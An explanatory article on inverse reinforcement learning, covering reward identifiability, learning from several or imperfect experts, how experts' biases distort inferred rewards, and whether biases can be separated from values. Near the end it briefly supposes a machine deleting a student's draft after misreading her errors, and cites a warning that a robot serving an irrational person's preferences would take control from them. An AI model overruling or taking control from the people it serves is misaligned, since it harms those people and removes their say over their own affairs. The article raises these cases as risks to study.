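Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, often setting it to zero. A softmax expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, so fixing the anchor rewards leaves exactly one possible reward function. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the inferred rewards are wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

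Suppose the courier's choices follow a softmax with a temperature of 1. The value of stopping is 0.6 higher than that of the other option, so the courier stops on 65 per cent of days. An economist who sets the rewards for direct delivery and onward delivery to zero will infer a reward of 0.6 for stopping.

Some of the economist's predictions are still correct. If the town introduces a toll that costs 1 on the onward delivery, both the true rewards and the economist's imply that the courier will stop on 43 per cent of days. With the breakdowns, however, the true rewards imply that the courier will stop on 23 per cent of days, while the economist still predicts 65 per cent, having assumed that the onward delivery was worth nothing anyway. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who show that important classes of predictions are robust in the same way as the toll prediction.

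Some anchors are credible. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serial fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. A reader who quits gets nothing more from the story, so it is reasonable to anchor the reward for quitting at zero.

### Experts in different environments

Observing a second expert can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. Suppose another courier has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.7, and stops on 45 per cent of days. The log-odds of stopping are 0.6 for the first courier and −0.2 for the second, a difference of 0.8. The only other difference is in the weight they give the reward for the onward delivery, which differs by 0.2, so that reward must be 0.8/0.2 = 4. With the shaped reward of −6, the second courier would stop on 86 per cent of days. The couriers' behaviour also shows that the reward for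 stopping is 3 less than the reward for direct delivery. It doesn't show the level of either reward, but that level doesn't affect any choice.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when two experts are enough. They build on a result by Cao and colleagues (2021). For a softmax expert at temperature σ, one can choose any value v for each state, and exactly one reward then fits the observed policy π:

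r(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

A second expert with the same reward gives a second equation of this form, with that expert's own policy, transition probabilities, discount factor and unknown values. Setting the two expressions for r(s,a) equal gives one equation for each pair of state and action, and two unknowns for each state. The experts fix the reward up to an added constant exactly when these equations leave a single degree of freedom. In matrix terms, let T₁ and T₂ be the two experts' transition matrices for a given action, and write the block

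[ I − β₁T₁ , I − β₂T₂ ].

Stacking these blocks for all the actions must give a matrix whose rank is one less than twice the number of states. Anyone who knows the two environments can check this before collecting any demonstrations.

Rolland and colleagues show that, however many experts there are, the condition always fails if part of the state evolves on its own, as the weather or the stock market does for most people. A bonus for sunny days would change nobody's decisions, so it cannot be inferred from them. For such cases they give a weaker condition, under which a reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment even if it is not the true reward. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features makes identification easier, because most potentials cannot be written in terms of those features.

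The method requires that the experts share a reward and that the researcher know each expert's discount factor. From his data on Harold Zurcher, Rust could barely distinguish a manager who looked far ahead from one who didn't look ahead at all. According to Rawat and Rust, Yao and colleagues (2024) showed that researchers can infer both the reward and the discount factors from the behaviour of experts with different planning horizons.

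### Experts who are known to be imperfect

Suboptimal experts can also help narrow down the possible rewards if we know a limit on how much worse they perform than an optimal expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) starts with one optimal expert and the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards under which that expert's policy is optimal. Each reward in the set is the sum of a potential-shaping part and a penalty on actions the expert never takes. The paper then adds experts whose policies fall short of the optimal one by no more than a known amount. If one of these experts takes an action that the optimal expert avoids and still does almost as well, the penalty on that action cannot be large.

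For example, suppose that a senior ambulance driver always takes A and a trainee always takes B. A supervisor knows that the trainee's choice is worse by at most 1 on the scale of the true reward, so b − 2a lies between 0 and 1. If the penalty for each minute is 0.5, the penalty for a crossing equals that for two to four minutes. From the senior driver's choice alone, we could infer only that it equals that for at least two. The trainee's behaviour adds no information if it matches the senior driver's or if the supervisor's bound is too loose. Such bounds restrict only the penalties, so potential shaping remains possible. Estimating the smaller set of rewards from samples also takes more data than estimating the original set.

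Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator has a declared bound on how far they fall short of the best policy. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody has tried before. Enough means that the share of time spent there, divided by the number of pairs already tried, exceeds the new demonstrator's declared bound.

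Kim and colleagues prove that, if the bounds are true, the best policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward in either of two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves much like the best policy and has a small declared bound. In the second, the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough, and their bounds are tight enough, that every seriously wrong reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound, even if no demonstrator performs well overall.

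They tested the second case on a grid with 20 hidden portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so 0 was ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this test, because it makes every policy optimal. For the same reason, constant rewards satisfy every bound and so always remain in the set. Kim and colleagues therefore select the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. A second test, with a small language model, checks more directly whether this works. The task was arithmetic with five software tools, and each demonstrator could use only one of them properly.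 With all five demonstrators, the learned reward scored the correct answer above one with at most one faulty step 75 per cent of the time. A constant reward would achieve 50 per cent, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent.

A declared bound can exclude the true reward if it is too tight, and it excludes little if it is too loose. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the result's performance on a validation test. But deciding what counts as good performance already requires some knowledge of the reward.

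## Does the learned policy inherit the experts' biases?

The learned policy usually inherits the experts' biases unless the behavioural model accounts for them. Boltzmann rationality accounts for random errors but not systematic ones, so the inference treats a consistent error as something the expert wants.

Suppose the ambulance driver overestimates the danger of crossings by a factor of 2.5. The weights inferred from the driver's choices are still 0.5 for a minute and 2 for a crossing, but with accurate beliefs the driver would give a crossing a weight of only 0.8. With that weight, route A is worth −5 and route B −(0.5 × 8 + 0.8) = −4.8, so B is better. The driver takes A 73 per cent of the time, and a policy that maximises the inferred reward always takes it.

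Optimisation has made the bias worse. Taking A instead of B is worse by 0.2, equivalent to a delay of 24 seconds. Averaged over all trips with this choice, the driver loses about 18 seconds and the policy loses 24. Optimisation helps when the choice is between A and C. If the driver's occasional choice of the slow route C is a random slip, the driver loses an average of 32 seconds a trip to an error the policy never makes. When the two choices come up equally often, the policy loses 12 seconds a trip and the driver 25, so the policy is better overall despite its stronger bias.

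Rawat and Rust point out that a policy that maximises a reward almost always picks a single action in each state, while recorded behaviour is usually mixed. Replacing the mixed behaviour with a single action amplifies the bias. A policy that picked routes at random with the softmax probabilities would take A 73 per cent of the time, as the driver does. Always taking A would be correct if the driver overestimated the danger by a factor of less than two, because A would then really be the better route.

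A good fit to the records doesn't rule out a bias. With no limits on the reward, the Boltzmann model can fit any expert who takes every action at least occasionally, as Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The inferred reward is still well defined, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that it may differ from the expert's own. Conversely, what looks like a bias may be a good decision based on something missing from the records, such as what a doctor saw at the bedside.

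### What false reward does each bias produce?

The ambulance driver overestimates the chance of an accident at a crossing. The driver wants to avoid accidents, so the weight on a crossing is the believed chance of an accident multiplied by the driver's reward for one. Suppose the real chance is 1 in 1,000, the driver believes it is 2.5 in 1,000, and the driver's reward for an accident is −800. The weight is then −2. A researcher who knows the real chance, and assumes the driver knows it too, will infer a reward of −2,000 for an accident. The resulting policy will go too far to avoid accidents everywhere, including where the driver judged the danger correctly.

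Overconfidence has the opposite effect. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) simulate players on a slippery grid who underestimate the chance of slipping. These players pass up a safe reward nearby and cross dangerous ground to reach a larger one. An observer who assumes the players know the risk will overestimate the distant reward.

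An observer who overlooks an expert's short-sightedness will underestimate distant rewards. The second courier in the previous section had a discount factor of 0.7 and delivered directly on 55 per cent of days. Suppose this low discount factor is due to impatience, and the courier would endorse 0.9 on reflection. Stopping at the depot is then worth 0.6 more than delivering directly. An observer who assumes that the courier already plans with 0.9 will infer that stopping is worth 0.2 less than delivering directly, as if the courier disliked the depot, and the optimised policy will never stop there.

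The same could have happened with Harold Zurcher's buses. If he was short-sighted, an analyst who assumed he planned ahead would infer running costs about forty times too low. A policy optimised for those costs would keep engines about as long as he did, and the analyst would mistake his short-sightedness for good planning.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses a simple model of risk aversion in which a gain of r feels like log(1 + r) and a loss of r feels like −c log(1 + r). With c = 2, an even chance of winning 5 or losing 3 feels like −0.5, although it gains 1 on average. A standard algorithm infers the felt values as the reward, so its policy always refuses the gamble. Refusing isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who will face the gamble only once may refuse it even after careful thought, but a company that faces it a thousand times a year probably shouldn't.

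An expert's habit can raise the inferred reward of almost anything. For example, a driver may keep using an old road after a faster bypass has opened. If the reward has a separate number for each road, as in the Google Maps study, the old road gets a high number. If the reward depends only on general features, the habit raises the weights of whatever features the old road has, such as trees or shops, and the policy then favours similar roads elsewhere.

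The driver may never have considered the bypass. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who showed that a wrong assumption about which options a person was choosing from can have catastrophic effects on the inference. Experts also change, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human errors assumes a fixed policy, which is wrong for someone who is still learning the task.

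### Which modelling errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate study an algorithm that assumes one behavioural model while the expert follows another. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were true. They call the assumption robust if this reward always has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies in the same order.

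For experts who take every action at least occasionally, they prove that the Boltzmann model meets the first standard if and only if the expert takes the best action more often than any other in every state. It doesn't otherwise matter how often the expert errs or which wrong actions the expert takes. The ambulance driver fails this test when choosing between A and B. A driver who overestimates the danger by a factor of 1.5 passes it for that choice, but fails when a crossing would save three minutes instead of two.

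By the stricter standard, a wrong temperature is the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model and the model that maximises causal entropy. The assumption that experts always act optimally isn't robust to any error, even by the first standard.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. The second case includes experts with false beliefs, because the algorithm needs the probabilities that the expert had in mind. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that there is no guarantee that small errors of this kind still lead to similar policies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that they would. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank policies identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards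 are about 0.5 apart. With any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, the distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

The reason is the same as when the environment changes. The theorems cover every possible reward, including those with large values that nearly cancel, like the courier's −88 and 104. A slightly wrong discount factor disrupts that cancellation.

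Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the expert's behaviour can imply very different rewards. For example, a driver who takes route A over route B 51 per cent of the time behaves almost exactly like one who does so 49 per cent of the time, but the two prefer different routes. They concede that such near-indifference is not very worrying in itself, but show that the problem remains even if all rewards must have the same overall size.

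The evidence is more encouraging for experts who are consistently a little wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert who behaves, in every environment, like a softmax expert with a reward close to the true one. The inferred reward then transfers to new environments about as well as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This could cover a driver who slightly exaggerates the danger of every crossing by the same factor. It doesn't cover most short-sighted experts, because the reward that would explain their behaviour changes with the environment.

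### How much harm do small errors do?

Hong and colleagues also begin with a worst case. They prove that an expert can differ from the assumed behavioural model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. In any environment with continuous actions, and for any model and any finite set of demonstrations, some such expert could have produced those demonstrations.

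The proof by Hong and colleagues imagines an expert who, under one particular reward, is much more likely to take the exact actions in the records, such as turning the wheel by 12.40 degrees rather than 12.41. The intervals around these actions are so narrow that the expert's overall behaviour hardly changes. Anyone who knew about this quirk would see the records as strong evidence for that reward, but an algorithm whose model of the expert omits it infers a different one. Hong and colleagues consider such experts unlikely in practice, which seems right.

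They then prove a reassuring result under two conditions. The data must single out one reward, and the policies must be "strongly log-concave" in the reward's parameters. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these conditions,

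average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the expert's policy and the assumed one).

The constant c measures how strongly log-concave the policies are. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the expert visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the error.

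For short-sighted experts, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount factor. But this bound can be far too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it allows a divergence of 200. They also find a simple navigation task that violates the log-concavity condition.

Their experiments therefore matter more than the bound. On three grids, they simulated players who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown reward parameter was the position of the landing pad, and the simulated pilots either misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In all the tests, small differences between the assumed and actual policies led to small errors in the inferred reward.

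The last test used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a behaviour clone on the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. Their assumed model mixed this clone with a near-optimal pilot. As the clone's share grew, the error in the inferred reward fell, and they saw no sign that a small modelling error could produce a terrible reward. But the mixture was certain to approach the true policy because the researchers already had that policy, whereas someone building a model of human error from psychology can't be sure that their changes will bring it closer to how people actually behave.

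Skalse and Abate object that distance between parameters is a poor measure of error, because two rewards with nearly equal parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. They add that real data rarely single out one reward. Both objections are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible, because each experiment had only one unknown number and so could not produce huge rewards that cancel out. Small modelling errors are therefore probably much less dangerous for a reward with a few well-chosen features than for one with millions of free parameters.

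### Biased behaviour can reveal more

If the algorithm knows the bias, biased behaviour can be more informative about the reward than optimal behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated biased people by changing parts of Bellman's equation, for example by shortening the planning horizon or making good outcomes seem more likely than they were. An algorithm that knew the exact bias then inferred the reward. In 20 small random environments, given enough data, every type of bias except the loss aversion in the gamble above led to better inference than optimal behaviour did, at least at some strength.

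One of their examples is a grid with a large reward far away and a small one nearby. An optimal player makes the long trip whether the small reward is worth 1 or nothing. A player who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything, so this player's choice shows whether the small reward has any value.

The same thing happened in a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, which gave different weights to speed. Drivers that planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four rewards, but those that planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake when their reward gave enough weight to speed. The algorithm gave the true reward a typical probability of 50 per cent when it learned from the three-step drivers, but only 25 per cent, no better than guessing, when it learned from the seven-step drivers.

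The advantage disappears if the algorithm has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the inference was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. A rough model of the bias often helped a great deal. In many cases the algorithm needed only the type of bias, not its strength, and even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. All the people in these tests were simulated, so their biases had an exact mathematical form, which real experts' biases may not have. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, considered learning the biases from data instead.

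### How rational should the algorithm assume the expert is?

Even the Boltzmann model requires choosing a temperature, or equivalently a rationality coefficient, which is 1 divided by the temperature. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues found that overestimating this coefficient can do serious damage, while underestimating it does much less.

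This is consistent with the theorem that a wrong temperature is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward that can grow or shrink to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues gave their algorithm only five pieces of feedback and a fixed list of 1,000 possible rewards. With so little data, a single mistake can mislead an algorithm set to treat mistakes as very rare. Suppose the ambulance driver takes route C, which is worse than route A by 1. With a coefficient of 1, this choice has a probability of 27 per cent under the true reward. With a coefficient of 5, the probability is only 0.7 per cent, so one such mistake nearly rules out the true reward.

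Ghosal and colleagues recommend measuring the coefficient by first asking people to pursue a known reward. In simulations, this improved the inference for short-sighted people and for those who cared only about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't improve the inference for optimists, whose behaviour sometimes didn't resemble a softmax for any reward. In a study of seven people using slippery controls, measuring the coefficient improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations. It made little difference when they only compared two paths, because they rarely made mistakes.

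When no measurement is possible, they advise assuming a low coefficient. One exception is an algorithm that chooses which kind of feedback to request. If it underestimates how reliable people's comparisons are, it may request demonstrations when comparisons would be more informative.

Lowering the coefficient makes the algorithm allow for more random slips, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. It rescales the ambulance driver's weights without changing their ratio, so the optimised policy still always takes route A.

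## Can experts' biases be separated from their values?

Chan and colleagues' algorithm learned a lot from biased people because it was given a description of their biases. Nobody has such a description for real experts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no algorithm can infer both the biases and the reward from the same records without further assumptions.

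### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a planner p. The planner, which the observer doesn't know in advance, turns any reward into a policy. It contains everything else that shapes the person's decisions, including false beliefs, limited foresight and bad habits. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

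Suppose the ambulance driver always takes route A (10 minutes, no risky crossings), whether the alternative is B (8 minutes, one risky crossing) or C (12 minutes, none). Every row of this table explains those choices perfectly, but a machine would act very differently depending on which row's reward it was given.

| How the driver plans | What the driver wants | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
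|---|---|---|
| Picks the best route, with accurate beliefs | To avoid minutes (0.5 each) and crossings (2 each) | Take A |
| Picks the route that seems best, but overestimates the danger by a factor of 2.5 | To avoid minutes (0.5 each) and crossings (0.8 each) | Take B when it is open |
| Picks whatever scores highest at once | 1 for doing what the driver does, 0 for anything else | Copy the driver |
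| Picks the worst route, with accurate beliefs | More minutes (0.5 each) and more crossings (2 each) | Take B or C, never A |
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | Nothing | Anything |

In fact, any reward can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives.

More observation doesn't help to separate biases from values. Watching experts in several environments can narrow down the reward if the behavioural model is known, but the proof of this already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose someone shows the driver the true accident figures, and the driver switches to B. The switch fits the obvious explanation, that the driver dislikes danger and had overestimated it, but it fits equally well a driver who enjoys danger and delay, overestimates the danger, and always picks the option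 they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that shows how large the possible harm is when a machine cannot rule out any reward. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Their argument has four steps:

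1. Anyone with a description of the planner and the reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The contrived pairs follow from the policy by equally short instructions, such as "score 1 for what the policy does and 0 for anything else". So they are hardly more complex than the policy.
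3. The contrived pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of the behaviour.
4. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction. So a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the contrived ones. It would have to include facts such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. They don't prove this, but their main result doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, it would be only slightly simpler than the contrived ones.

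Whether a margin counts as small depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right answer has a one-character name, but its designer would have to know the answer already. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, and neither does requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. Requiring similar complexity would exclude the contrived pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another elsewhere.

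An algorithm that has only behaviour and a general preference for simplicity cannot reliably find out what a person values, though it may still predict the person's behaviour very well. This impossibility result no longer applies once somebody adds a strong enough assumption about the planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, or about the reward, such as that a doctor wants the patient to live. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that they can't come from observation alone.

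Knowing how a person reached a decision might help too. In one of their examples, Alice has a full house at poker, which Bob can beat only with four tens, but Bob is betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, given his confidence, that he does have them. Both explanations fit her call, but the rewards they assign her are exact opposites. Someone who could read the steps of her reasoning could tell which was right, but would first have to work out what each step in her brain meant, which is hard.

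### Learning the planner

Shah and colleagues tested how much an algorithm can learn about the planner under fairly weak assumptions. They model the planner as a neural network whose layers approximate repeated applications of Bellman's equation. The network takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Where the reward is known, they can train the network to act as the demonstrator does. Where it is unknown, they can then hold the network fixed and adjust an estimate of the reward until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

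They assumed throughout that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out the opposite reward, because someone could also choose the worst option in every environment. They therefore tried adding either of two assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learns the planner from tasks where the researcher knows what the demonstrator wants, and the algorithm uses it to infer the rewards in other tasks.
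- **The demonstrator is close to optimal.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. The algorithm then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

The tests used grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. One simulated demonstrator planned optimally, and the other five were overconfident, underconfident, short-sighted, or inconsistent over time in one of two ways. Each simulated demonstrator had a version that always took the action it rated best and a noisy version that chose by softmax. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrated policies and, in the tests where some rewards were known, the rewards for 7,000 of them.

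The table shows what percentage of the maximum true reward a policy earned when it was optimal for the inferred reward. Each of the first two columns averages six demonstrators.

| Method | Consistent | Noisy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, assuming it is close to optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
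| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

Learning the planner did better overall than making either standard assumption. But without known rewards, its main advantage was that nobody had to specify whether the demonstrator was noisy, and someone who knew that could have done almost as well by picking the better standard assumption. Known rewards helped most with noisy demonstrators who were inconsistent over time, where the score rose from about 76 per cent under Boltzmann rationality to nearly 99 per cent.

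The network was also an imprecise planner. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner led to 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, while learned planners led to about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results suggest that the biases alone did little harm in these grids. An exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality still averaged 95 per cent for the five consistent but biased demonstrators, though only 48 per cent for the noisy ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that finding the best square is often enough, since a policy can then go there and stay. Errors in the inferred reward would do more harm in many real tasks.

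### Learning from labelled examples

A more direct approach is to skip the planner and train a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) does this with examples in which both are known. For each training task, the network learns to predict the rewards of a sample of states from some recorded behaviour. It can then predict rewards for a new task where only the behaviour is available.

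Given enough data and a flexible enough network, this method provably approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows. The demonstrators can err in any way, as long as their behaviour in the new task comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulations where a robot arm had to reach a target, even demonstrations that always aimed for the wrong place did little harm if the error was consistent, because the network learned to reverse it.

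In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. The demonstrators only gestured towards the goal, without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822, where 1 means the object reached the goal and 0 means it got no closer. A policy trained on the true reward scored 0.903, and methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. On Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator.

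The researchers took the labels from the simulator, whose rewards they already knew. They usually provided 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. When the demonstrations circled a point away from the goal, the score for picking and placing was 0.78 with the full data, but 0.02 with only 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. When the labels missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks there.

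It is hard to see who could supply such labels for the decisions of real doctors or engineers. Researchers could watch these experts play games with a known score, much as Ghosal and colleagues did to measure how rational people were. But the researchers would have to assume that experts make the same mistakes at work as in the game. Shah and colleagues think people probably have different biases in different tasks, because they rely on rules of thumb specific to each task.

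### Describing a particular limit

Researchers can also model a specific human bias and infer its strength along with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a delay of d divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). Someone who discounts this way will plan to wait for the larger sum, then change their mind once the smaller one is available immediately.

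In the paper's main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. She is "naive" because she didn't foresee the temptation. Beth, who is "sophisticated", foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given a person's path, the algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random noise. Unless Alice is moving very randomly, she must be naive and must prefer the café overall, or she wouldn't have headed for it. But she can't prefer it by too much, or she would have resisted the doughnuts.

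If Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of ambiguity more generally, including what an agent might do in new conditions when its behaviour reveals only part of its beliefs about the world.

In another case, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that this person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' algorithm, which allows for time inconsistency, instead favoured the café, but only with a probability of 0.59.

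Evans and colleagues checked whether such inferences were plausible by asking 120 people to rate explanations of Alice's or Beth's path. After seeing two earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café, participants gave the highest ratings to yielding to temptation for Alice and to avoiding it for Beth. This is good evidence that the algorithm explains behaviour as people do, but it can't show that the explanations are true, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no preferences to check.

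People also have limited attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model drivers who leave some objects out of their plans. Their method takes the reward as known and infers which objects a driver tends to overlook. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers on a grid, it estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well. It was less accurate about parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually paid attention to any that mattered, whatever their bias. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from real recordings. It has not yet inferred the biases of any human driver, and the paper leaves inferring the reward at the same time to future work.

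Banerjee and colleagues also tried to explain a driver who tended to overlook ice with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The method could adjust the amount of randomness, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice. The resulting policy was much more erratic than the driver and sometimes never reached the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. A more flexible reward could have fitted the driver far better by treating the inattention as a liking for ice. When a reward with only a few adjustable numbers fails to fit, the researcher can see that something is wrong with the behavioural model.

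### Does better prediction mean a better reward?

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used data from 52 participants who crossed simulated roads on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated motorway. The researchers assumed that each person had one reward but looked further ahead in some situations than in others. They trained several policies on the same reward, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps before relying on an estimate of later rewards. Another network then set the weight of each policy in each situation.

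This improved the predictions. In episodes held out from training, the model's most probable action matched the participant's 64.7 per cent of the time in the pedestrian task, compared with 54.9 per cent for standard adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. In the driving task, the match rate was 71.8 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the standard method.

But behaviour cloning, which infers no reward, did better still, with 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The inferred rewards changed little. Their correlation with the standard method's rewards was about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the driving task, close to the correlation between two training runs of the same method. So the better predictions seem to come mainly from a better model of planning. Kim, Jeong and colleagues say they don't treat the reward as an identifiable ground truth.

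They also looked for outside evidence that the inferred foresight was real. In the pedestrian task, inferred foresight varied less in more anxious participants, with a correlation of −0.295. After they controlled for task scores, the correlation was −0.225 and no longer statistically significant.

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, a method could predict a demonstrator's moves well and still infer the reward badly. When they trained the planner and the rewards together without first teaching the network to plan optimally, it predicted 72.4 per cent of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new mazes, more than any other method. Yet its inferred reward led to only 2.6 per cent of the maximum true reward. The exact planner predicted 25.7 per cent of the moves, partly because several moves often tied for best, but its inferred reward led to 98.1 per cent of the maximum.

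An incorrect reward can still predict an expert's behaviour accurately, because the prediction combines the inferred reward with the inferred planner, and an error in one can cancel an error in the other. A machine that optimises the reward discards the inferred planner and uses its own, so the errors no longer cancel. In the most extreme case, the inferred reward is the reverse of the true one and the inferred planner always picks the worst option by that reward. Together they predict perfect behaviour, but a machine that maximises the reversed reward does the worst thing possible.

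### Who decides what counts as a bias?

Calling a decision biased means saying that the person should have decided differently, and no record of decisions can establish that. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. When a person smokes every day but wants to quit, Evans and colleagues treat the wish to quit as the person's value and the smoking as a failure to act on it. Most people would agree, but this is still a judgement about which of the two should count as the person's value.

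People often agree about such judgements, which suggests to Armstrong and Mindermann that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. But participants in a study by Slovic and Tversky (1974) disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Researchers can try to separate experts' biases from their values by making assumptions about either. Every method does this to some extent, and stating the assumptions at least lets others criticise them. Assuming that trained experts are not trying to fail seems safe, but more specific assumptions are riskier. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that can explain errors only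 by impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so the student can rewrite it. Attributing a bias to people also gives a machine a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

Researchers could also ask the experts. A doctor can say whether an unusual prescription was a slip, a habit or a deliberate choice. But the answer is also behaviour, produced by the same planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values depend on the order of the questions, and that people often fail to see their own biases. Asking therefore also requires the assumption that a considered answer is a better guide to someone's values than a hurried action. This seems reasonable if the aim is to find what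 experts value on reflection.

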